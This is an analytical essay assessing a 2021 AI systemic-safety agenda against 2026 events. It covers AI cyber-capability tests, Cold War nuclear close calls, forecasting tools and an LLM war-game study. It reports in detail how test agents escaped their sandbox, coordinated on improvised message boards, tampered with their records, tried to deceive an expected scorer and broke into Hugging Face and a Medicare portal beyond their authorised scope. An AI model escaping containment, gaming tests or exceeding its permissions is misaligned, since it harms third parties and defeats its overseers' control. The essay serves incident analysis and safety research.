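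Kroll and colleagues cite the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues among works that treat AI as so novel that established ideas of safety no longer apply. They also class alignment, stress-testing by simulated attack, and filters as improvements to components. The first criticism is only partly right. Hendrycks and colleagues do expect older methods of software safety not to carry over to machine learning, but they also rely on research into high reliability organisations and on the history of aviation. The second criticism is harder to answer, because the two directions the 2021 paper develops under systemic safety, machine learning for cybersecurity and machine learning for better decisions, both consist of building more models.

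Khlaaf objects to the idea of alignment itself. She treats doing what people intend as an ordinary requirement, whereas safety concerns the harm a system may do even when it meets its requirements. For example, a driverless car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn, and the safety requirement is that it must not force other road users to brake or swerve sharply. Even if society's intentions already include not causing crashes, as an advocate of alignment could reply, somebody still has to discover the harms that no one thought to mention, and that requires studying the car in traffic.

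Flehmig and colleagues propose to repair the risk formula by adding a variable for how well the AI system, its operators and the organisation fit together. The variable ranges from 0 to 2, lowering the risk when it is below 1 and raising it when above. The researchers admit that they have no validated way to measure it, and that the traditional formula can already include such influences, though analysts may overlook them there. If the variable is a multiplier, it can at most double the risk, whereas the common cause in the example of the four safeguards raised it a hundredfold. A bad fit between people and machines raises risk by making failures coincide, which a single correction factor describes poorly.

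The 2021 paper already contains the best reply to the critics. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that technical solutions have limits and that policy and governance will be integral to safe deployment. They expect most of their readers to be machine-learning researchers, and ask them to apply their existing skills to the hazards around models. This is sensible advice for an individual, since someone who can build an intrusion detector will probably do more good that way than as a mediocre regulator. But it does not show that the surroundings need tools most.

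Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that revealed how vulnerable the bank's bonds were to a rise in interest rates. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later it collapsed. Large internet companies handle breakdowns of their own services better, using a practice called site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance how much failure the company will accept, and when a service exceeds that budget, the company delays new launches. Leaders can overrule the budget, but they must then account for the decision in a written review. The practice uses ordinary measurements, and it works because the company decided beforehand to act on them. The company also has an incentive to do so, because it loses money when its service is down. Where outsiders bear the losses, Kroll and colleagues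 expect that the commitment will have to come from regulation.

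## Insecure software and infrastructure

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their account of systemic safety with deliberate attacks on computers. They describe three ways insecure software can lead to catastrophe. Attackers can take over an AI system by breaking into the ordinary programs around it, steal a model that its developer considers unfit for release, or use AI to attack power grids and other infrastructure more cheaply and quickly than before.

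### Takeover, theft and cheaper attacks

An attacker can take over an AI system without exploiting a flaw in the model. AI systems run on ordinary operating systems, read from ordinary databases and sometimes control machinery, so an attacker who breaks into the surrounding software can feed the model false data or redirect its commands. Alignment offers little protection, because an attacker could deliberately supply false readings, like those that set off MCAS, to a system that works exactly as its owners intend.

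An attacker may also steal the model itself, which is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, or train it further for another purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues give this risk one sentence, noting that some systems may be unsuitable for proliferation and will need secure computers. Theft deserves more attention because a company can regain control of a hijacked server but cannot recall a copied file.

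On cybersecurity, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) focuses mostly on attacks that AI makes easier. It predicts that machine learning will open hacking to more people and make attacks larger, faster, stealthier and more often successful. Hacking required specialised skills in 2021, and the paper warns that the barrier to entry "may decrease sharply" if people could fine-tune the best models (train them further) for hacking. It describes the severity of this risk as speculative.

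| Route | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Attackers, and the powers that the AI system gives them | The software around the model that attackers can reach | How easily that software gives way, and whether anything limits the system's commands |
| Theft | A dangerous model in a thief's hands | The machines and people with access to the weights, then everyone the thief can target | Weak security at the developer, then weak defences among later victims |
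| Cheaper attacks | The number and skill of attackers who use AI | Infrastructure that attackers can reach over a network | Unrepaired flaws, and slow recovery after an outage |

Hendrycks and colleagues worried that the balance could become lopsided once attackers had many options that cost almost nothing. An attacker who wants money will strike when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost. To use invented figures, an attack that costs 10,000 dollars and succeeds one time in 20 is profitable only against targets worth more than 200,000 dollars. If AI cuts the cost to 500 dollars, the attack becomes profitable against any target worth more than 10,000 dollars, and there are far more of those. To restore the old threshold, defenders would have to cut the chance of success to 1 in 400. In the risk formula, cheaper attacks raise the hazard, because more people attack, and the exposure,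 because they attack more targets. The calculation applies less to governments, which could already pay, and to people who want destruction at any price.

### Cyber capability in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, provides the best measurements to compare with the 2021 forecast. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. In Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* (2026), AISI says that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them.

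Each of these exercises tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that one system had completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. These are rough estimates, since six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent.

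AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that month, uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of the longest tasks a model can complete by itself with a given reliability, measured by the time human experts need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not say whether they had started a faster trend or were only a jump above the old one.

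These numbers have several limitations. Nobody was watching for the intruder or trying to expel it from the simulated company network, and the trend covers only a narrow set of tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI calculated the February figure at 80 per cent reliability and with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. That cap probably makes the newest models look weaker than they are. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in AISI's tests, older models stopped advancing through the 32 steps early, while the newest progressed rapidly beyond a million tokens.

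Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same data. He calculates that, at April 2026 prices and reliability, a human expert would do Mythos Preview's job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. He also points out that the model's results on capture-the-flag tasks lie roughly on the existing trend. His calculation, published on a personal blog, is a fair objection to the claim that AI had already made attacks cheap. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the barrier to entry had fallen. People without the skills cannot easily hire a reputable expert to commit a crime, so they gain from a tool even if it costs more than an expert would.

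The forecast was therefore right about the direction, but progress needed less help than Hendrycks and colleagues had imagined. They had pictured people fine-tuning a model for hacking, whereas AISI thinks that cyber skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. A developer can then produce a model that is dangerously good at hacking without intending to. It is less clear how much easier hacking has become for ordinary criminals, because AISI measures what models can do when a government laboratory sets them up, and developers place filters on the versions they sell.

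Evidence on infrastructure is more limited. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had solved it. This partly supports the 2021 warning about power grids, but the simulated plant has no engineers who can switch to manual control, so the result doesn't show how long a real outage would last.

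### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company with its own defenders that runs a website where people publish AI models and the data for training and testing them. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, 898 tasks that each require a model to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The models ran as agents, using tools and working for long periods without human direction. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It kept the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct access to the internet, but they got out.

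Two long accounts appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. For the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and records at OpenAI's invitation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI.

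The trouble began in training on 8 May, when OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through a shared service that supplied software packages, but failed. Four days later another agent left a note on that service asking whether any other agent had a missing file. Such notes grew into a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service, and an internal team had noticed both the board and the forbidden access.

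On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the package service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaw and withdrew the password that many agents had shared. It resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

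Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and others set up a new board the same day. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator access on several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed odd behaviour inside its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day.

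Investigators disagree about the motive. Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test, after the agent inferred that the site might hold the solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already had a way to work out the answers. The agents had inferred from a published paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by forbidden means, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to deceive this scorer. OpenAI had never installed such a check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

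The table sorts the failures that the two accounts describe.

| Where the failure lay | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Models | Pursued a passing score by forbidden means, persisted when the intended method did not work, joined an attack that they recognised as out of scope, and tampered with their own records |
| Test environment | Contained tasks that no model had ever solved, connected supposedly separate agents to one service with undiscovered flaws, and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's products |
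| Target | Processed uploaded data in a way that let intruders run commands, and held credentials that let them spread; some users had also left working passwords and keys on the public internet |
| Organisation | Did not act on the signs from May, let a run continue after the June alert, restarted the tests too early, and learned of the attack after its victim did |

Some hazards come from both a model and its surroundings. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents when they succeeded by probing systems they were supposed to leave alone, and that this probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Agents did it most often when tools they expected were missing or broken. By July the hazard was inherent to the models, but faulty surroundings during training had helped create it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion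 formed in May* reports the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had.

The intrusion does not match any of the three routes from 2021. The AI system took control of insecure software, first its developer's and then another company's, rather than an outsider using insecure software to take control of the AI system. A serious attack took place without human hackers, as the forecast about cheaper attacks implied, but no person intended it. The attack was probably also expensive, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them run for days. Wijk and colleagues estimate that analysing the records alone took about 400,000 dollars of their computing credits.

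The case is also relevant to the theft of model weights. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, the kind of model that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted kept on secure computers. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and access to the company's system for storing secrets. A human trying to steal weights would surely start by seeking similar access. OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data. It afterwards moved the prototype's weights into restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys.

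### Whether one change would have prevented it

OpenAI repaired the flaw, but the agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild, and they later got past the network controls through previously unknown flaws. Repairing a single flaw is less effective against agents that keep searching than against a hazard that stays still. In an invented example, a sandbox has 50 possible ways out, each with a 1 per cent chance of being open. An intruder who tries three of them succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. Agents that try all 50 find a way out about 39 per cent of the time, and closing one of the 50 barely changes this. A large number of agents with plenty of time will find most of the weaknesses.

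A sandbox with no connection to any shared service would have removed most of those ways out at once, so it is the best candidate for a single change that would have been enough. OpenAI eventually did something close to this when it removed the package service from that environment, though agents can no longer fetch software that some tasks need. Isolation also has to hold at every level. On 9 July two agents gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox, and one of them then tried to reach the internet. The outbound network controls blocked it, but it later found a way around them through the package service.

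OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This evidence about impossible tasks is less conclusive than it looks, because difficulty could explain part of the gap. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the harder their task was and the longer they worked on it. If the unsolved tasks were removed, agents might behave the same way on the hard tasks that remained. A rerun without the impossible tasks could test this, but OpenAI has deactivated the main model and closed it even to its own researchers.

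OpenAI says two other measures would also have worked. In a new test after the incident, the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that software that reads the models' reasoning as they work would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Both claims are uncertain. OpenAI calls the experiments on its product safeguards preliminary. If a hundredfold reduction applied equally to all 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and each main discovery in the attack came from a single agent that then shared it. Seven agents might or might not have had enough partners to get far. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the staff who received the alert of 27 June let the run continue. That decision is the most obvious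 candidate for an organisational failure. But OpenAI halted some tests a week later and then restarted them without having understood the problem, so a pause in June might have ended the same way.

The target could also have stopped the attack. If Hugging Face's users had not left their credentials in public, or if its servers had processed uploads more safely, the agents would have needed another way in. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that detection was hard because the successful path was "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones", in a record of 17,600 actions. Like false alarms, the attackers' failed attempts bury the alarm that matters.

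Nobody outside OpenAI has tested which change would have been enough. Wijk and colleagues agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate, which did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI responded. They think the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their inquiry to the period from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the period formally began on 26 June, although nearly all the records they saw date from 7 July or later. Both accounts exclude May, when the behaviour developed.

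OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted every important redaction. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigation objected to these terms and asked for the access that US transport investigators have after a crash. METR wants such inquiries to go further, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions one method, removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Without such experiments, the claim that better training would have prevented the attack remains plausible but unproven. The claim that a sealed sandbox would have prevented it is better supported, because agents cannot attack a website they cannot reach.

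The surroundings also determined how far the damage spread once the agents were out, though some of this was luck. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day.

The agents' aim also limited the damage. They wanted a passing score, and according to Constellation Research, the only customer-facing data they compromised were five datasets with solutions to security tests. Agents with the same access that wanted to cause destruction could have done far more damage. The models' behaviour therefore created the hazard and partly determined its severity, while the surroundings gave the agents a way out and a way in, and delayed detection. Agents do not all behave alike, and Wijk and colleagues quote one that recognised the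 attack as malicious and refused to take part.

### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in 2026 that misconfigured tests had let their models reach real organisations. This kind of failure requires less wrongdoing by the model than OpenAI's case, in which agents had to defeat controls that the company believed were secure, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that they were out of scope. If a test leaves a way out open by mistake, a model following its instructions to attack a practice target can end up attacking a real one without defeating any control, and it may have no indication that the target is real.

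Checking the settings before a test prevents this kind of accident whatever the model's goals are, while better alignment helps only if the model can tell that it has left the exercise. Misconfigured tests are therefore a clearer argument for work on the surroundings than the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents kept looking for new weaknesses after OpenAI had closed the first. The harm from a misconfigured test still depends on the model's skill, because a weak model that reached a real network would probably do no damage there.

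Misconfiguration cannot explain everything that went wrong at OpenAI, and some of the behaviour is not unique to that company. Wijk and colleagues note reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. Each developer can isolate its own test environment, but that protects only against agents running inside it. Agents that behave the same way also run on customers' computers, where the customer decides what they can access.

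## Poor decisions by institutions

The OpenAI staff who received the alert of 27 June decided to let the test continue, and with a better monitor the decision would still have been theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues regard poor decisions, like insecure software, as a way that a model's surroundings can lead to catastrophe. They argue that reliable AI systems will not ensure safety if the institutions that steer them make poor decisions. They focus more on governments and military command centres than on companies, and above all on crises, because they expect the most pivotal decisions to be made then. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that in a crisis leaders may have little foresight, passions run high, and a decision may have to be made so fast that it rests on gut reaction.

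Alignment offers only partial protection against poor decisions by institutions. A system aligned with its operator carries out the operator's orders, including rash ones. A system aligned with society as a whole might refuse a rash order, but armed forces would probably not buy a command system that could refuse orders.

### Three close calls in the Cold War

Hendrycks and colleagues support their claim by analogy with nuclear weapons, which they describe as a reliable technology that became especially unsafe during the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls. Historians have studied three of these incidents, which the paper does not describe, closely enough to separate the effects of faulty equipment from those of human judgement.

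On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers tracked the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice charges to make it surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Its cooling had failed, its batteries were nearly flat and it had lost contact with Moscow, so the crew could not tell whether war had begun. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, helped calm him. Other veterans dispute parts of this account. The broken equipment made the crew desperate, but the danger came mainly from two navies misreading each other. Washington had sent Moscow a description of its signals, but Soviet submarine officers later said they never received it.

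On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike because data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars that fed the system, found no sign of missiles, and ended the alert after about six minutes. The officers' judgement was sound, but the equipment and the procedures for testing it were at fault.

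On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would not begin with five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov later said he had been about 50 percent sure. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation anyway, so it is uncertain how close this came to causing a war.

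Two of the three incidents began with a malfunction, and in all three somebody's doubt kept the situation from getting worse. They cannot show that human judgement is reliable, because if it had failed, there might be nobody left to record it. But they fit awkwardly with a principle that Hendrycks and Mazeika quote in their questionnaire for researchers, that "any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable", because the warning systems of 1979 and 1983 needed people who were willing to doubt them.

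A calculation with invented figures shows why disbelief was reasonable. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 each year, and a warning system always detects a real attack but also gives one false alarm a year. An alarm is then real about once in 10,000 times. If a second, independent system that wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000 also confirms this one, the chance that the attack is real rises to 1 in 11. If a political crisis raises the yearly chance of attack to 1 in 100, the same readings from the same equipment imply a 10 in 11 chance that the attack is real. Political tension can therefore make an ordinary malfunction far more dangerous, which is the best argument for the analogy. Petrov's alarm came less than a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

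### What Sagan's history adds

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American nuclear record to compare Perrow's theory of normal accidents with the more hopeful research on high reliability organisations, and found that the record supported Perrow more strongly. In one of his cases, from the last day of the Cuban crisis, a radar station at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. The operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for a real attack. In 1979 NORAD again mistook a simulation for an attack. Sagan argued that military organisations learned slowly from such incidents, partly because people had reasons to hide or play down their mistakes.

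In another of his cases, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for a saboteur, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm there, and pilots prepared to take off in interceptors carrying nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them on the runway. Institutions had built these alarms to make the weapons safer, but at a tense time the alarms created a new hazard.

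Sagan's cases support the claim that surroundings can make weapons unsafe, but they fit less well with the claim that the technology itself was dependable. Warning radars and their software were part of the technology, and they malfunctioned repeatedly. The bombs were not always dependable either. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that only a single switch had prevented one of them from causing a nuclear explosion.

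Technical safeguards also reduced the risk from people. From the early 1960s the United States fitted coded locks to many of its weapons, so that a crew or a thief could not use them without a code from higher up. Such a lock on B-59's torpedo would have removed the captain's choice, whatever he believed about the war above him. After 1979 NORAD moved its tests to a separate site, which made the same mistake harder to repeat. The governments also changed the surroundings, most famously by setting up a hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963. The Cold War is therefore evidence for both technical safeguards and changes to the surroundings.

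The closest AI counterpart of a coded lock on a warhead is a model that will not act beyond what somebody has authorised. The analogy is weakest here because a warhead has no aims, so a person always had to make the final mistake, but nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. An AI agent can create a crisis as well as make one harder to manage.

Like the agenda, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* attributes the current nuclear danger to humans. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* lists several ways in which AI built for limited tasks could raise the risk. A brittle automated system could launch weapons without anyone intending it. AI could also degrade the information that leaders receive, so that they launch when better information would have stopped them. In the second case, AI reliability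 and the quality of human decisions are hard to separate, because a flawed model causes the bad decision.

### Forecasts and overlooked considerations

Hendrycks and colleagues propose two kinds of tool for political leaders and command centres, an approach they call speculative. One kind would estimate the probabilities of events in the coming months or years. They expect machine learning to combine more information than people can, faster and without party loyalty. The other kind would raise considerations that leaders had overlooked. It could find similar cases from history, supply base rates (how often such things usually happen), suggest options and point out trade-offs. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that it could detect inconsistencies in a leader's thinking. In 1979, the most useful consideration for such a tool to raise would have been that someone might be running a test.

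Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In October 2025 it reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. These correspond to typical errors of about 28 and 32 percentage points. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 is now an old model and the gap has probably narrowed, but the institute based its projection on a trend, so it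 does not show that models have caught up.

Even a model that matched the superforecasters on this test might be little help in a nuclear crisis. Suppose an event happens on one day in 1,000. A forecaster who says every day that it will not happen has a Brier score of 0.001. One who correctly gives it a 0.1 per cent chance each day scores 0.000999. The scores are almost the same, but a leader needs to be able to tell these forecasters apart.

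Hendrycks and colleagues suggest testing forecasting systems on pivotal historical events, using only data from before each event. These are the right kind of event to test on, but the test is hard to run on language models, because their training data usually includes the outcomes of events such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. There are also too few such events to show whether outcomes that a system gives a 5 per cent chance happen 5 per cent of the time.

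The agenda warns that people may rely on a forecasting tool too much. It cites research on risk compensation, the tendency to behave less carefully when one feels protected. A 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gives some reason for this concern. They let 991 people consult a language model while making forecasts. One version followed the methods of good forecasters, and the other gave overconfident advice that neglected base rates. Both improved people's accuracy by roughly a quarter, compared with a group that used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. This suggests that assistance can be valuable, but also that many people could not tell good advice from poor, or did not need to for these questions.

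Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a forecast can encourage its users to take risks. For example, a leader might hold back from an action when the danger is unknown, but go ahead if a trusted system estimates a 2 per cent chance of war. If the estimate is accurate and the leader takes ten such gambles, the chance that at least one ends in war is about 18 per cent. An accurate tool can therefore raise the total risk by making each gamble look acceptable.

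Hendrycks and Mazeika call the whole area tentative. They also worry that work on forecasting may be hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable in general, which would make it less useful for safety. This concern seems justified, since a system that understands world politics well enough to advise a president would have many other uses.

### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have had language models act as leaders instead of advisers. In a February 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models could announce one intention and act on another, and their possible moves ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. Full strategic attacks were rare.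 No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply.

The models had nothing to lose in these games and may have treated them as contests to win. They also made the decisions themselves, whereas a person who asks a model for options can reject them. But the result is a bad sign for using models as advisers to prevent inadvertent escalation, because a model that overlooks retreat when it plays the leader may also fail to suggest it.

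The best comparison with people is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues. It compared 214 national security experts, who worked in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with teams simulated by language models. The models and the experts agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive and were considerably affected by changes to the scenario. Neither study tested the agenda's proposal. Doing so would require human teams to face the same crisis with and without an AI adviser.

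### The Medicare portal

The agenda concerns political leaders, but in 2026 the companies that develop AI also had to make urgent decisions. In June an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent had already failed to reach non-public data at another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

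The warning took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | OpenAI had not yet found the breach in its own records |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI knew, but had not told the Australian government |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia, which runs the portal, was checking the report and passing it upwards |

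The first period of delay arose because OpenAI did not know about the breach. It found the breach when it reviewed billions of test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, by October the company was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day on its search for similar incidents and had notified more than 100 organisations. Better monitoring should shorten delays in discovering a breach. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it told the state of New South Wales about a later intrusion within 48 hours. But by then the company had also promised to notify victims before it fully understood an incident, so better monitoring may be only part of the reason for the faster notice.

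The 29 days are more important for the argument, because OpenAI already had the essential information. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney two reasons: the company had wanted to understand more of the facts, and staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. If that is the whole explanation, a better adviser might have helped by asking who else needed to know. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports his conclusion that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

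Another possible explanation is that disclosure would have embarrassed the company. Nobody has shown that this motive delayed the Australian warning, but there is some evidence of it in an earlier case. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters wrote about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on staff, but the employees' complaint was about executives. If the employees are right, the company had the information and an incentive to withhold it, and a forecasting tool would not have fixed that.

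The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days. OpenAI had emailed an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and then a weekend followed. Services Australia confirmed the weakness five days after the email and took the portal offline that evening, but rated the incident as low in impact. Its security chief also planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent, so the government had its own interest in controlling the news. As with B-59, somebody had sent the crucial message, but it did not reach the people who needed it in time. *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then expressed the country's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

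Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and Kwon said that OpenAI would welcome it. A legal deadline would address both explanations for the 29 days, caution and embarrassment, by leaving companies less room to wait. It would work less well where only the company knows about an incident. Kwon accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, so a reporting law would need some way for regulators to check companies' records.

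### When information changes a decision

Information changes a decision only if it shows that another choice would be better for the decision-maker. In an invented example, a company would earn 50 million dollars by releasing a model, and an accident would cost 1,000 million, of which the company would bear 100 million. The company would gain on average if the chance of an accident were below 50 per cent. If the release also earned society 50 million, society would gain on average only if the chance were below 5 per cent. If the company believed the chance was 2 per cent and a new test showed that it was 20 per cent, society would want to stop the release, but the company would still expect to profit from it.

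Making the company pay the full cost of an accident would lower its threshold to 5 per cent, but without the test it would still believe the risk was 2 per cent and go ahead. In this example, only the test and the change in incentives together stop the release. The case for forecasting and advisory tools is therefore strongest where the people who decide also bear the consequences. Leaders in a nuclear crisis, who might die in the war, are more often in that position than a company whose accidents mostly hurt others.

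OpenAI did act on unwelcome test results in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company cancelled an October launch after internal tests showed that the model deceived users more than its predecessor had. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a "trade-off" and said that the model had not quite met the bar. OpenAI had planned to build the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and it cancelled the launch shortly before its developer conference.

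This is good evidence that information can outweigh a commercial incentive, but the incentive was weaker than usual. After the summer's intrusions, another incident would have badly hurt OpenAI, which lowers the threshold in the same way as making the company pay. Customers would also dislike a model that misreports its own work, so safety was partly good for sales. The decision also applied to public release, and a stricter standard for launches would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face or the entry into the Medicare portal, because the main model in the first and the agent in the second were both unreleased.

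## Competition and conflict between rivals

When OpenAI cancelled its October launch, it gave its rivals time to catch up. A company in this position may judge the danger correctly and still release its model, because it expects a less careful competitor to take its place otherwise. If every company reasons this way, dangerous models reach the public even though each company made a sensible choice given what the others were doing. Besides insecure software and poor decisions, rivalry is a third way a model's surroundings can lead to catastrophe. Better information does little to prevent it, since everybody may already know the risk.

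Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI systems are more likely to fail or be misdirected when their surroundings are "insecure or turbulent". They address insecurity in their work on cybersecurity. They never define turbulence, but they use the word for Cold War politics and for uncertain, fast-changing situations in which leaders must decide. Their introduction describes how companies often put low costs and an early launch ahead of safety, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, and how lobbying or the fear of falling behind other countries can hold regulators back. Strong safety rules almost always follow a disaster, which is too late if the disaster is permanent. They also expect future crises to be dangerous because states keep turning machine learning into weapons.

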